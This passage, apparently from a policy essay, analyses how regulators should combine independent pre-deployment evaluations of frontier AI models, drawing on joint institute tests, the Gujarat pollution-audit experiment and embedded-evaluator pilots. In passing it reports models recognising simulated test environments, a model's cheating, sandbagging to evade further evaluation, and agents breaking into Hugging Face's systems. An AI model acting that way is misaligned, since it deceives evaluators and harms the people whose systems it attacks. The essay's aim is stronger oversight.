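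All evaluators necessarily test the same model, so if it behaves better whenever it recognises a test, it can mislead all of them. Among the 156 English tasks in the Network's exercise, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases for one model and five for the other in which the agent seemed to know that its environment was simulated. These counts come from older models and simple tools, so they are weak evidence of how often current models notice.

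### What happened when several institutes tested the same model

Governments have tried joint testing several times since 2024, usually to improve methods rather than to check one another's verdicts. The American and British AI safety institutes began with Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before its release in October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* calls this a joint evaluation, but MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". They published only the American results for biology, so readers can't compare the two institutes' findings on biological risk.

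US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran their own tests of OpenAI's o1 model, covering biological, cyber, and software and AI development abilities. They also worked together to improve their methods and interpret the findings. This cooperation probably helped both notice mistakes, but it also makes any agreement between their conclusions less informative than if each had worked alone.

The Network's first exercise, under its earlier name, is the clearest comparison of institutes running the same test. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported how teams from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used GSM8K, a set of primary school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions.

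| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers | SQuAD2.0, F1 score (an accuracy measure out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the Singaporean and American teams used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points at first, about 13 times the American team's stated margin of error of 0.5. After sharing their code and reading through the model's answers together, the teams traced the gap to differences in how they extracted final answers from the model's text and how long they allowed its reasoning to be. Once they aligned both, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

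Repeating the same maths test was useful because it revealed that one team was extracting answers differently. A larger sample or a closer look at the questions would not have revealed this. But the final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams reached it by making their methods more alike. If they had all used too short a reasoning limit, their scores would have matched just as closely, even though all of them were too low.

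On the reading test, the teams deliberately gave the model different instructions. The American team spent extra time improving its instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning. The model scored 9.4 points higher in the American team's test than in the British team's.

If the reading test had measured a dangerous ability and the regulator's limit had been 80, Britain and Singapore would both have cleared the model, and a majority vote would have accepted it. They would have agreed because neither had tried as hard as the Americans to bring out the model's best performance. A regulator worried about a dangerous ability should therefore not take a vote or an average. Attackers will use the best instructions they can find, so the highest score from a sound test is usually the best guide.

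The second exercise by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), examined whether results change with the language of the test. Korea AISI, South Korea's AI safety institute, lists among the lessons that grading is inherently subjective and that translations are imperfect. Two institutes can therefore disagree about a model even when neither has made a technical mistake.

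Seah and colleagues describe the hacking part of the third exercise, in which the British, European and Australian teams agreed on common starting settings, such as ten attempts per task. Each team then varied different settings. The exercise therefore measured how much the settings affected the results, rather than how closely the institutes' results matched.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. One model succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level tasks, and the other succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. In the main statistical analysis, changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. However, the teams could have missed a real effect of the instructions, because they had time for only two alternative sets and the margins of error were wide. That may be why the result seems to conflict with the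 reading test, where instructions apparently made a big difference. Another possible reason is that the American team in the first exercise had spent time tuning its instructions to the test.

A regulator could reasonably conclude that a second laboratory may add little if it only changes the instructions slightly, but could add a great deal if it uses different tasks. The gap between the two benchmarks shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on the evaluator's choice of tasks. It doesn't prove the regulator's conclusion, since much of the gap reflects how hard Cybench is.

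### What makes a second evaluation informative

The Frontier Model Forum says an outside assessor can either confirm the developer's work, for example by running the same tests again, or do what the Forum calls a robustness assessment, which tests the same safety claim with the assessor's own methods. The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far below the danger threshold, while a model near the threshold might benefit from both. The Forum's members are the companies that would be assessed, so they have an interest in light requirements, but this advice seems sensible because an error in carrying out a test is unlikely to change the verdict on a model far below the threshold.

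The same distinction applies when the second evaluator is checking another outside laboratory. Repeating the test would catch a mistake like the one behind Singapore's low maths score, but not a misnamed file or a lenient grader that both laboratories use. A different method can catch these shared errors, but if the two results disagree, it won't be immediately clear whether the cause is the tasks, the tools or a mistake by one of the teams.

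A regulator can get some of both benefits from a single additional evaluation. The new laboratory could begin by repeating a small part of the first laboratory's test, perhaps a tenth of the tasks, with identical settings. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, one of the laboratories has probably made a mistake, and they can look for it before going further. The new laboratory would then spend the rest of its time on tasks it wrote itself, using its own agent and having people check a sample of the automated grades.

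If the laboratories discuss their results early, they may talk each other out of a correct finding. After its first exercise, the Network suggested that teams register their methods before testing. A regulator could also require each laboratory to file its results before seeing the other's. The laboratories could still correct errors together afterwards, as the three institutes did, but the regulator would have both the original and the corrected figures.

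Giving laboratories different access to a model can be as valuable as giving them different tasks. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which evaluators who could see a model's internal state attacked it more effectively than those who could only send it requests, which is called black-box access. If the first laboratory had black-box access, the second could receive a version that it may train further, or at least one without safeguards. It could then find abilities that the first could not. Both laboratories would need to test exactly the same underlying model, because otherwise an update might explain a difference between their results.

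New staff help, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that a different employer isn't enough. People with the same training tend to find the same things difficult. A second team of machine learning researchers will probably add less than a team that includes, say, penetration testers (people whom companies pay to break into their networks) or laboratory biologists. The Frontier Model Forum also sees value in assessors who bring methods from cybersecurity and safety engineering.

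Two evaluators can do better than if their errors were unrelated. If the second laboratory concentrates on the hazards that the first was most likely to miss, their errors can be negatively correlated. In the example where each evaluator misses 20% of hazards, a correlation of −0.2 would reduce the chance that both miss a given hazard to 0.8%. To choose which hazards to concentrate on, the second laboratory needs to know the first one's methods but not its results.

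The regulator needs the same information. Each report could list any financial ties the evaluator has to the developer, the benchmarks, agent software, grading models and contractors it used, the access it received, and the model version it tested. Two reports with nearly identical lists would count for little more than one, even if the laboratories had never been in contact.

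## Independence from the developer

Laboratories can also err in the same direction because they all depend on the same developer. If a company chooses and pays the laboratories that test its model, and controls their access to it, each laboratory has a reason to judge the model leniently. A regulator can't remove that reason by requiring more laboratories.

Suppose a laboratory with no ties to the developer misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time. Three others are just as skilled but depend on the developer, and in half of all cases its pressure leads all three to play down whatever they find. Overall, all three will clear a dangerous model 50.4% of the time. Even a hundred such laboratories would all clear it half the time, so one independent laboratory is a better safeguard than any number of dependent ones.

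If pressure from the developer is weak enough to soften reports in fewer than one case in six, two laboratories that depend on the developer, but whose errors are otherwise unrelated, will together miss less than the independent one. A regulator needs to know how often pressure changes a report. Nobody seems to have measured this for AI, but economists have measured something close to it for pollution audits.

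### Five decisions that create dependence

How far an evaluator depends on a developer comes down to who makes five decisions:

- who selects the evaluator
- who pays, and whether the fee depends on the result
- who grants access to the model, the documents and the staff
- who controls what the evaluator publishes
- who can end the contract or decline to renew it

An evaluator that developers don't pay can still depend on them in other ways. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR reports that METR has disclosed an incentive to stay on cordial terms with them, because it works with unreleased models and uses the companies' products without paying for all the computing.

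### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which the factory hires and pays. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the state could decertify dishonest auditors. But a factory could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, so some auditors probably weren't taking all of them.

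Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly placed 233 plants under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
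2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

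Near the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a fall of about 80%. The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly at the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties.

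Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's work under the two systems and found that the same firms told the truth more often when the plant no longer hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The researchers introduced the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could still bribe its auditor, and without random assignment, an auditor would still profit from being known as lenient.

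I don't expect the same 80% for AI, because many of the Gujarat auditors seem to have made up readings, and there is no comparable evidence about AI laboratories. Back-checks are also easier for pollution, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney without first deciding how to score something like GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

The back-checks suggest a cheaper alternative to requiring two evaluations of everything. Gujarat's new system needed to repeat only about one reading in five, because auditors didn't know which ones would be repeated. An AI regulator could likewise commission replications of one evaluation in five, chosen at random. But with only 30 evaluations a year, that would mean six replications, and a laboratory that does two evaluations a year could easily go years without having one replicated. The regulator would probably have to check a larger share at first.

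### Choosing the mildest report

A developer that can hire several evaluators and withhold any of their reports could get a dangerous model accepted even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated. The table gives the chance that the regulator accepts a dangerous model.

| Laboratories hired | Regulator sees every report and rejects on any warning | Developer submits only the mildest report |
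|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 67% |

The same three evaluations can cut the risk of accepting an unsafe model to less than 1% or raise it to almost 50%, depending on who chooses which reports the regulator reads. A regulator that receives one clean report can't tell whether there were other reports it didn't receive.

Registering every evaluation in advance would stop the developer from leaving out bad results, because each test would be on record before anyone knew how it would turn out. Before a laboratory got access to the model, it would file an entry with the regulator naming the model version, the hazard, the planned number of trials and the date of the report. The entry would stay open until the laboratory filed its results or explained why it had stopped. American law already requires something similar for most drug trials.

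The rule would have to cover every outsider who tests the model before release, including those whose work the developer calls consultancy or a trial run. Otherwise developers would try several laboratories in unregistered tests and register only the one that had already given a favorable result. The laboratory should register the test, since it has less incentive than the developer to leave it out.

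The EU's Code partly solves this problem, because a developer that signed it would break its commitments by hiding an evaluator's report. But without a register, the AI Office may never learn that the report exists.

Registration does not stop a developer from picking a lenient laboratory in the first place. To prevent that, someone else has to choose the evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

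### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let in "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said these evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

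The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists the terms evaluators want. They would have no other significant business with the developer and receive no payment that depends on their findings. They would also have access equal to that of highly privileged employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Anthropic's first arrangement arguably fell short of the condition on other business. It pays the consulting firm Accenture to supply evaluators, and NPR reports that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, which a small non-profit might not be, but size is weak protection when the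 client also buys other services. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest accounting firms in the world, overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron, which was paying it millions in consulting fees.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. A regulator shouldn't count the four firms' work as four evaluations of one claim. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will look at alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

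Transluce published its terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares them with the two systems in Gujarat.

| Decision | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting the evaluator | Plant | Researchers, at random | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff |
| Paying | Plant | Central fund, flat fee | No fee; OpenAI covers the computing |
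| Granting access | Plant, at visits arranged in advance | The same, plus unannounced back-checks | OpenAI, which decides on each request for more |
| Controlling the report | Auditor, who sends it to the plant and the state | The same | Transluce, subject to OpenAI's redactions |
| Ending the contract | Plant can hire someone else | Plant can't dismiss the auditor | Not stated |

The pilot removes the fee but leaves most other decisions with OpenAI. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

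Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits they worked under. But if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

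Access to a developer's staff does little for evaluators if the staff are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

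Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but concludes that the pilots fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. That seems right to me, though the pilots are still much better than a few days of sending requests to a model from outside.

### How much access is enough

The Code asks developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels to define that term more precisely. At the lowest level, evaluators have minimal information and black-box access, which can include reading the model's written reasoning. This might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. At the middle level, they see some of the model's internals and get substantial information about it, which might suit a model with a significant jump in ability. At the highest level, they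 have white-box access, meaning they can examine the model's internal workings in full and train it further.

Charnock and colleagues suggest the highest level of access in cases that include models whose release depends on the evaluation's result. Read literally, that would cover every evaluation a regulator relies on to accept a model. Few if any outside evaluators get that level of access today.

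A developer can weaken an outside evaluation by giving evaluators too little time, even if it doesn't interfere with their methods or findings. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a model's public release.

### Who decides what the public reads

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over whole reports.

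Transluce's agreement also bars it from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though a regulator would need those results to decide about an unreleased model. Transluce's complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the terms don't mention a regulator.

Even evaluators who control their own reports may hold back. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood investigated. They planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. They changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, though they say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after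 serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls.

I find this the most telling evidence on AI so far. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and were unusually open about the pressure. But the pressure came from the risk of losing access, so paying them from another source wouldn't have removed it. Only a rule requiring developers to give evaluators access would have done that.

### Scoring evaluators in the EU

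The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to discuss the requirements at an online workshop on July 15, and people from 19 organisations attended. The AI Office published its report on October 21 with the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

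Participants generally liked the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clearer criteria for scoring financial and management independence. The AI Office says the report reflects its current view, which may change as the field develops.

The Code's exemption for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator would be harder to claim if the AI Office had already given several laboratories high scores. But if the office set the passing score so high that hardly any laboratory met it, the exemption would become easier to claim.

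A single score for an organisation can also hide differences between its contracts. Anthropic's publication terms depend on how long it has known the evaluator, so the same evaluator could have much more freedom with one developer than with another. The AI Office should also score each engagement on the five decisions above.

### Pooled funding

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent non-profit. The non-profit would select and pay evaluators, rotate them after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies in 2025.

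The fund would take over the first two of the five decisions, selection and payment. It closely resembles the Gujarat system, except that the researchers in Gujarat raised the money themselves, so the experiment didn't test a fund that the audited companies pay for. Koivula and Tlaie don't discuss this difference. If contributions are voluntary, a company that dislikes the fund's evaluators can threaten to stop contributing. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it needs a law.

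Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should start the fund. The Forum could raise money quickly, but its members shouldn't have a say in which laboratory evaluates which model. Assigning models at random to qualified laboratories would be an inexpensive way to prevent that.

### The developers' case for limits

Developers have good reasons not to give outside evaluators full access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can retrain a model and study its safety filters learns how to get round them, and that this knowledge would help attackers if it leaked. Even limited technical data can reveal a model's size and design. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

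Other industries protect similar secrets with accounts that expire, logs of every file opened, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. Evaluators can also run some deeper tests through a controlled interface without getting a copy of the model. These measures take staff time but do not change the findings.

Some of the precautions Reuters reports are more worrying. Developers have discussed having their employees watch embedded teams, which would discourage frank conversations. Another idea is to bar evaluators from working at two developers at once. That seems reasonable for individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, each would depend on a single developer, and developers would have fewer to choose from.

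Confidentiality is harder, because the facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones needed to judge its model's risk. The AI Evaluator Forum accepts redactions that protect intellectual property, privacy and security, provided they have a time limit. For regulatory acceptance, a simpler solution is to send the regulator the full report, as drug companies routinely do with trade secrets at the FDA, and settle disputes about the public version later.

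The last objection is that there aren't enough qualified people without ties to the industry. The field has only a few dozen organisations, according to an estimate quoted by NPR, and the safety consultant Robin Bloomfield told NPR that people with the right expertise will usually have had some contact with the companies. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) sees those ties as a reason for distrust, pointing to staff who used to work for developers and to money from effective altruism, a charitable movement whose donors often worry about AI catastrophe. Such donors seem more likely to push evaluators towards finding danger than towards missing it, but laboratories with the same donors may well share blind spots.

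A regulator that excluded everyone with ties to developers might have nobody left to hire. It could instead require evaluators to disclose those ties, bar staff from evaluating companies in which they hold shares, and bring in universities and government laboratories. It could also stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators. This would not shrink the supply of evaluators, since the Gujarat experiment achieved its results with audit firms that were already in the market.

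## Rules for deciding how many evaluations are enough

Even if developers no longer choose their own evaluators, the regulator still needs a rule for how many evaluations to require. The rule has to specify which risks evaluators must test and how many times they must test each one, because a total number of evaluations determines neither.

### Replication and coverage

A law that simply required "five evaluations" could be met by evaluating five different risks once each. This would give the regulator good coverage, since most of the relevant risks would have been tested, but no replication. Five evaluations of cyber risk would also meet the requirement, and they would provide replication for that risk but leave the others untested.

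Regulators should usually require one evaluation of each risk before requiring a second evaluation of any. Suppose 10% of models pose a given risk, and an evaluation misses 20% of those. The first evaluation catches 8 dangerous models in every 100 submitted. A second evaluation with unrelated errors catches only 1.6 more, because just two are left to find. Testing a neglected risk is therefore worth five times as much as retesting one that is equally likely and equally harmful.

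A model shouldn't be able to make up for failing a test for one risk by passing tests for others. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) analyses rules that require a model to pass a certain number of tests out of a set, and limits these rules to tests of a single criterion. Pollanen gives each mandatory requirement a separate check that the model must pass.

### What each kind of outside assessment is for

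The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) adds a third type of assessment to the confirmation and robustness assessments described earlier, one that supplements the developer's expertise. Confirmation can take three forms, and only one involves running a test.

| Kind of assessment | What the outsider does | What it can miss | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation: replication | Runs the developer's test again | Faults in the test's design | A new measurement of the same claim |
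| Confirmation: methodology review | Checks whether the test measures the right thing | Mistakes made while running the test | No new measurement |
| Confirmation: holistic review | Checks the reasoning from the results to the safety claim | Safeguards that work worse in practice than on paper | No new measurement |
| Robustness | Tests the same claim with its own methods | Whatever its own methods overlook | A new measurement with fewer shared faults |
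| Supplementation | Designs tests in a field the developer knows too little about | Depends on the test | Often, coverage of another risk |

When an outside laboratory replicates a developer's own test, the regulator still has only one independent evaluation. Supplementation may not provide even one, because the Forum describes it as help for the developer's internal assessment, and the developer may keep the results private.

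According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors seldom repeat a whole set of tests. They more often repeat those whose results are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold. For example, if a developer reports that its model falls just short of the danger threshold for doing AI research on its own, an outside assessor might rerun only the tests of that ability.

### What one clean result tells a regulator

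The value of a second evaluation depends on how many unsafe models developers submit and how often evaluations are wrong. Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, 100 of them unsafe, and an evaluation misses 20% of the unsafe models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. These error rates are invented because evaluators rarely know their actual rates.

A single evaluation clears 20 of the 100 unsafe models and 855 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a cleared model is unsafe is therefore

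0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.023

or 2.3%, down from 10% before the test.

If a second evaluation has unrelated errors, it clears 4 of the remaining 20 unsafe models and 812 of the 855 safe ones. A model with two clean results then has a 0.5% chance of being unsafe. If the two evaluations' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second clears 12 of the 20 unsafe models, and the chance rises to 1.5%.

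The second evaluation also blocks more safe models. If a model must pass both, and their false alarms are unrelated, the regulator blocks nearly 10% of safe models instead of 5%.

The share of submitted models that are unsafe can matter more than the number of evaluations. If 1% were unsafe, a model with one clean result would have a 0.2% chance of being unsafe, which is lower than the chance after two clean results in the main example. If 30% were unsafe, the chance would be 8.3% after one clean result and 1.9% after two.

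### Comparing the rules

The next table shows the results of applying six rules to the same 1,000 models, assuming that errors are unrelated and that the regulator stops commissioning evaluations once the outcome is settled.

| Rule | Unsafe models accepted, out of 100 | Safe models blocked, out of 900 | Evaluations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 20 | 45 | 1,000 |
| Two, and the model must pass both | 4 | 88 | 1,875 |
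| Three, and the model must pass all | 1 | 128 | 2,691 |
| Three, and the majority decides | 10 | 7 | 2,118 |
| One, with a retest after a warning that can overturn it | 36 | 2 | 1,125 |
| One, with a second if a clean result sets off a trigger | 8 | 49 | 1,101 |

Requiring a model to pass every evaluation accepts the fewest unsafe models but blocks the most safe ones. A majority vote among three evaluations makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single evaluation does. Compared with requiring a model to pass both of two evaluations, the majority vote accepts about six more unsafe models and blocks about 81 fewer safe ones. Leaving aside the cost of testing, the majority vote is better as long as accepting an unsafe model is less than about 13 times as bad as blocking a safe one.

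For catastrophic risks, the ratio is surely higher than 13. A majority can also hide a serious warning. If two evaluators clear a model and one flags it, the model has a 7.3% chance of being unsafe, about three times the chance after a single clean test. The evaluator that flagged it may have found the danger because it tried harder, as the American team did in the joint reading test.

Extra evaluations can lead a regulator to accept more unsafe models if a clean retest cancels an earlier warning. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed that if independent tests don't show a model to be acceptably safe, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. More tests make sense after an inconclusive result. But suppose each test independently misses 20 of every 100 unsafe models. If a clean retest cancels a warning,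 the regulator accepts 36 of them instead of 20, because the models caught the first time get a second chance to pass. A retest should overturn a warning only if it also identifies what went wrong in the first test.

The last row assumes that the trigger selects 15 of the 20 unsafe models that the first evaluation missed, and one in ten of the safe models it cleared. A second evaluation then catches 12 of the 15. Giving every cleared model a second evaluation would catch 16 of the 20, but would take 875 extra evaluations instead of about 100. A good trigger can provide three quarters of the benefit with less than an eighth of the extra evaluations. A trigger that selected one cleared model in ten at random would catch only one or two more unsafe models.

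### Rules for large sets of tests

Rules that require a certain number of passes are more useful when tests are cheap and numerous, as automated benchmarks are. Pollanen imagines a developer that has 1,000 unacceptable models and 10 acceptable ones, and wants 99% of the models it releases to be acceptable. Each test passes 30% of the unacceptable models and fails 5% of the acceptable ones. If the tests' errors are unrelated, the developer can meet its target by requiring 15 passes out of 20 tests, and it keeps nearly every acceptable model. Requiring all 20 passes would keep only 36% of them.

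Correlated errors remove most of this freedom. If a model must pass every test, the developer needs 8 tests when errors are unrelated, 74 at a correlation of 0.3 and 5,182 at 0.5. With 5,182 tests, the rule rejects more than 90% of the good models. Pollanen's correlation applies to underlying scores, not to passes and failures, so 0.5 here doesn't mean the same as a correlation of 0.5 between two laboratories' misses. The pool of candidates also has a much higher share of bad models than a regulator is likely to see, because developers discard most of their bad models themselves.

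Pollanen's warning about guesswork still applies to regulators. With 12 tests and a smaller pool, a developer that assumes a correlation of 0.2 expects 94% of the models that pass every test to be acceptable. If the real correlation is 0.4, only 62% are. Requiring only 11 passes when the correlation is 0.2 would lower the share to 79%, so misjudging the correlation lowers it more than relaxing the rule does.

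Adding evaluations may not be enough to reach a target. Suppose the evaluators of the regulator's 1,000 models rely on a shared component that misleads all of them in 10% of unsafe cases, as in the earlier example of a common grading model. Two clean results leave a 1.5% chance that the model is unsafe, and three leave 1.3%. A fourth doesn't lower the chance further, because each added evaluation blocks more safe models but catches hardly any more unsafe ones. To get below 1%, the regulator would have to replace the shared component.

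### When a second evaluation is worth its cost

A second evaluation is worth doing when the expected harm it averts exceeds the cost of the evaluation and the delay. In the main example, a model with one clean result has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and a second evaluation whose errors are unrelated to the first's would catch 80% of unsafe models. The expected harm it averts is therefore about 1.8% of the harm that accepting an unsafe model would cause.

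The only available price estimates are for audits. Brundage and colleagues put the lightest kind they describe at $300,000 to $600,000, "with very high uncertainty". Suppose the second evaluation costs $500,000 and delays the release by two weeks, each week of delay costs the developer and the public $5 million, and a false alarm takes ten more weeks to clear up. The delay figures are invented to show the method.

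1. The evaluation costs $0.5 million.
2. The two-week wait costs $10 million.
3. There is a 4.9% chance of a false alarm, which would cost $50 million, so its expected cost is $2.4 million.
4. The total is about $12.9 million.
5. Dividing that by 1.8% gives a break-even harm of about $710 million.

The table below shows the result of this calculation for each further evaluation. "Partly shared errors" means that in half of all cases the evaluators rely on the same component and make the same mistake.

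| Evaluation | Break-even harm, unrelated errors | Break-even harm, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| First | $160 million | $160 million |
| Second | $710 million | $1.4 billion |
| Third | $3.3 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Fourth | $16 billion | $32 billion |

On these assumptions, a regulator should require two evaluations if an unsafe model would do $1 billion of harm, but only one if the evaluations' errors are partly shared. If the harm would be $10 billion, it should require three whether or not errors are shared. If the harm would be $100 million, it shouldn't delay the release for even one, though it might still want a test that takes two days and costs $20,000.

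The harm in this calculation is the average over all unsafe models, most of which may never cause a disaster. If one unsafe model in 100 would cause a $100 billion disaster and the others would cause no harm, the average is $1 billion. The calculation also assumes that blocking a model prevents the harm. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model that no regulator can stop, a second evaluation prevents less harm.

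Most of the cost of a second evaluation comes from delay. If both laboratories tested the model at the same time, the second evaluation would add no delay, and its break-even harm would fall from $710 million to about $165 million. A regulator that expects to need two evaluations should therefore ask for both at the start.

The developer pays for the evaluation and loses revenue while it waits, but other people would suffer most of the harm from an unsafe model. So even an honest developer that weighed only its own costs and benefits would order too few evaluations.

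A dollar figure is a poor guide when the harm is mass death or can't be undone. The regulator could instead set the highest probability of danger it will tolerate. If that limit is 1%, one clean evaluation isn't enough in the main example. Two clean evaluations are enough if their errors are unrelated, but not if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

### Triggers for a second evaluation

A regulator that doesn't want two evaluations of everything needs to say in advance what would make it ask for a second. These triggers seem defensible:

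- The result is close to the threshold. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), which discusses the AI Act's accuracy requirement, asks what part of a measurement's range of possible values should fall above the acceptance threshold. For a dangerous ability, a regulator could ask for a second evaluation whenever the confidence interval reaches the danger threshold. It should do the same if another reasonable scoring rule would change the verdict, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon.
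- The model is of a new kind. Evaluators have no similar model to compare it with, and their methods may not bring out its abilities. The regulator should also start from a higher chance of danger, which makes a single clean result less reassuring.
- The possible harm is severe or irreversible. The regulator knows this before any testing begins, so both evaluations can run at once.
- The outside evaluator and the developer disagree. If the developer's own test raised a warning and the outside laboratory found nothing, the regulator shouldn't simply rely on the outsider.

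Disagreement between two evaluations is a strong reason to add a third. If both tests have the error rates in the main example, one warning and one clean result leave a 27% chance that the model is unsafe, nearly three times the 10% chance before any test. A clean result from a third evaluator lowers it only to 7.3%. The third evaluator should therefore look for the cause of the disagreement, starting with the tasks on which the two tests differed.

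If the first result determines whether a second evaluation is needed, a model that deliberately underperforms or an evaluator with weak methods can produce a score far below the threshold, and no second evaluation will take place. Random checks like those in Gujarat would catch some of these cases. A regulator could also ask for another evaluation when the first was rushed or the evaluator had very limited access.

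Someone also has to decide whether a trigger applies, and leaving this to developers would be risky. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition, so no one can tell whether a result is close to them. Companies have since revised some of these policies, but a regulator would still do better to write the thresholds itself.

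### Grading depth instead of counting

Brundage and colleagues propose grading audits by depth. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, whether those are good or bad for the company.

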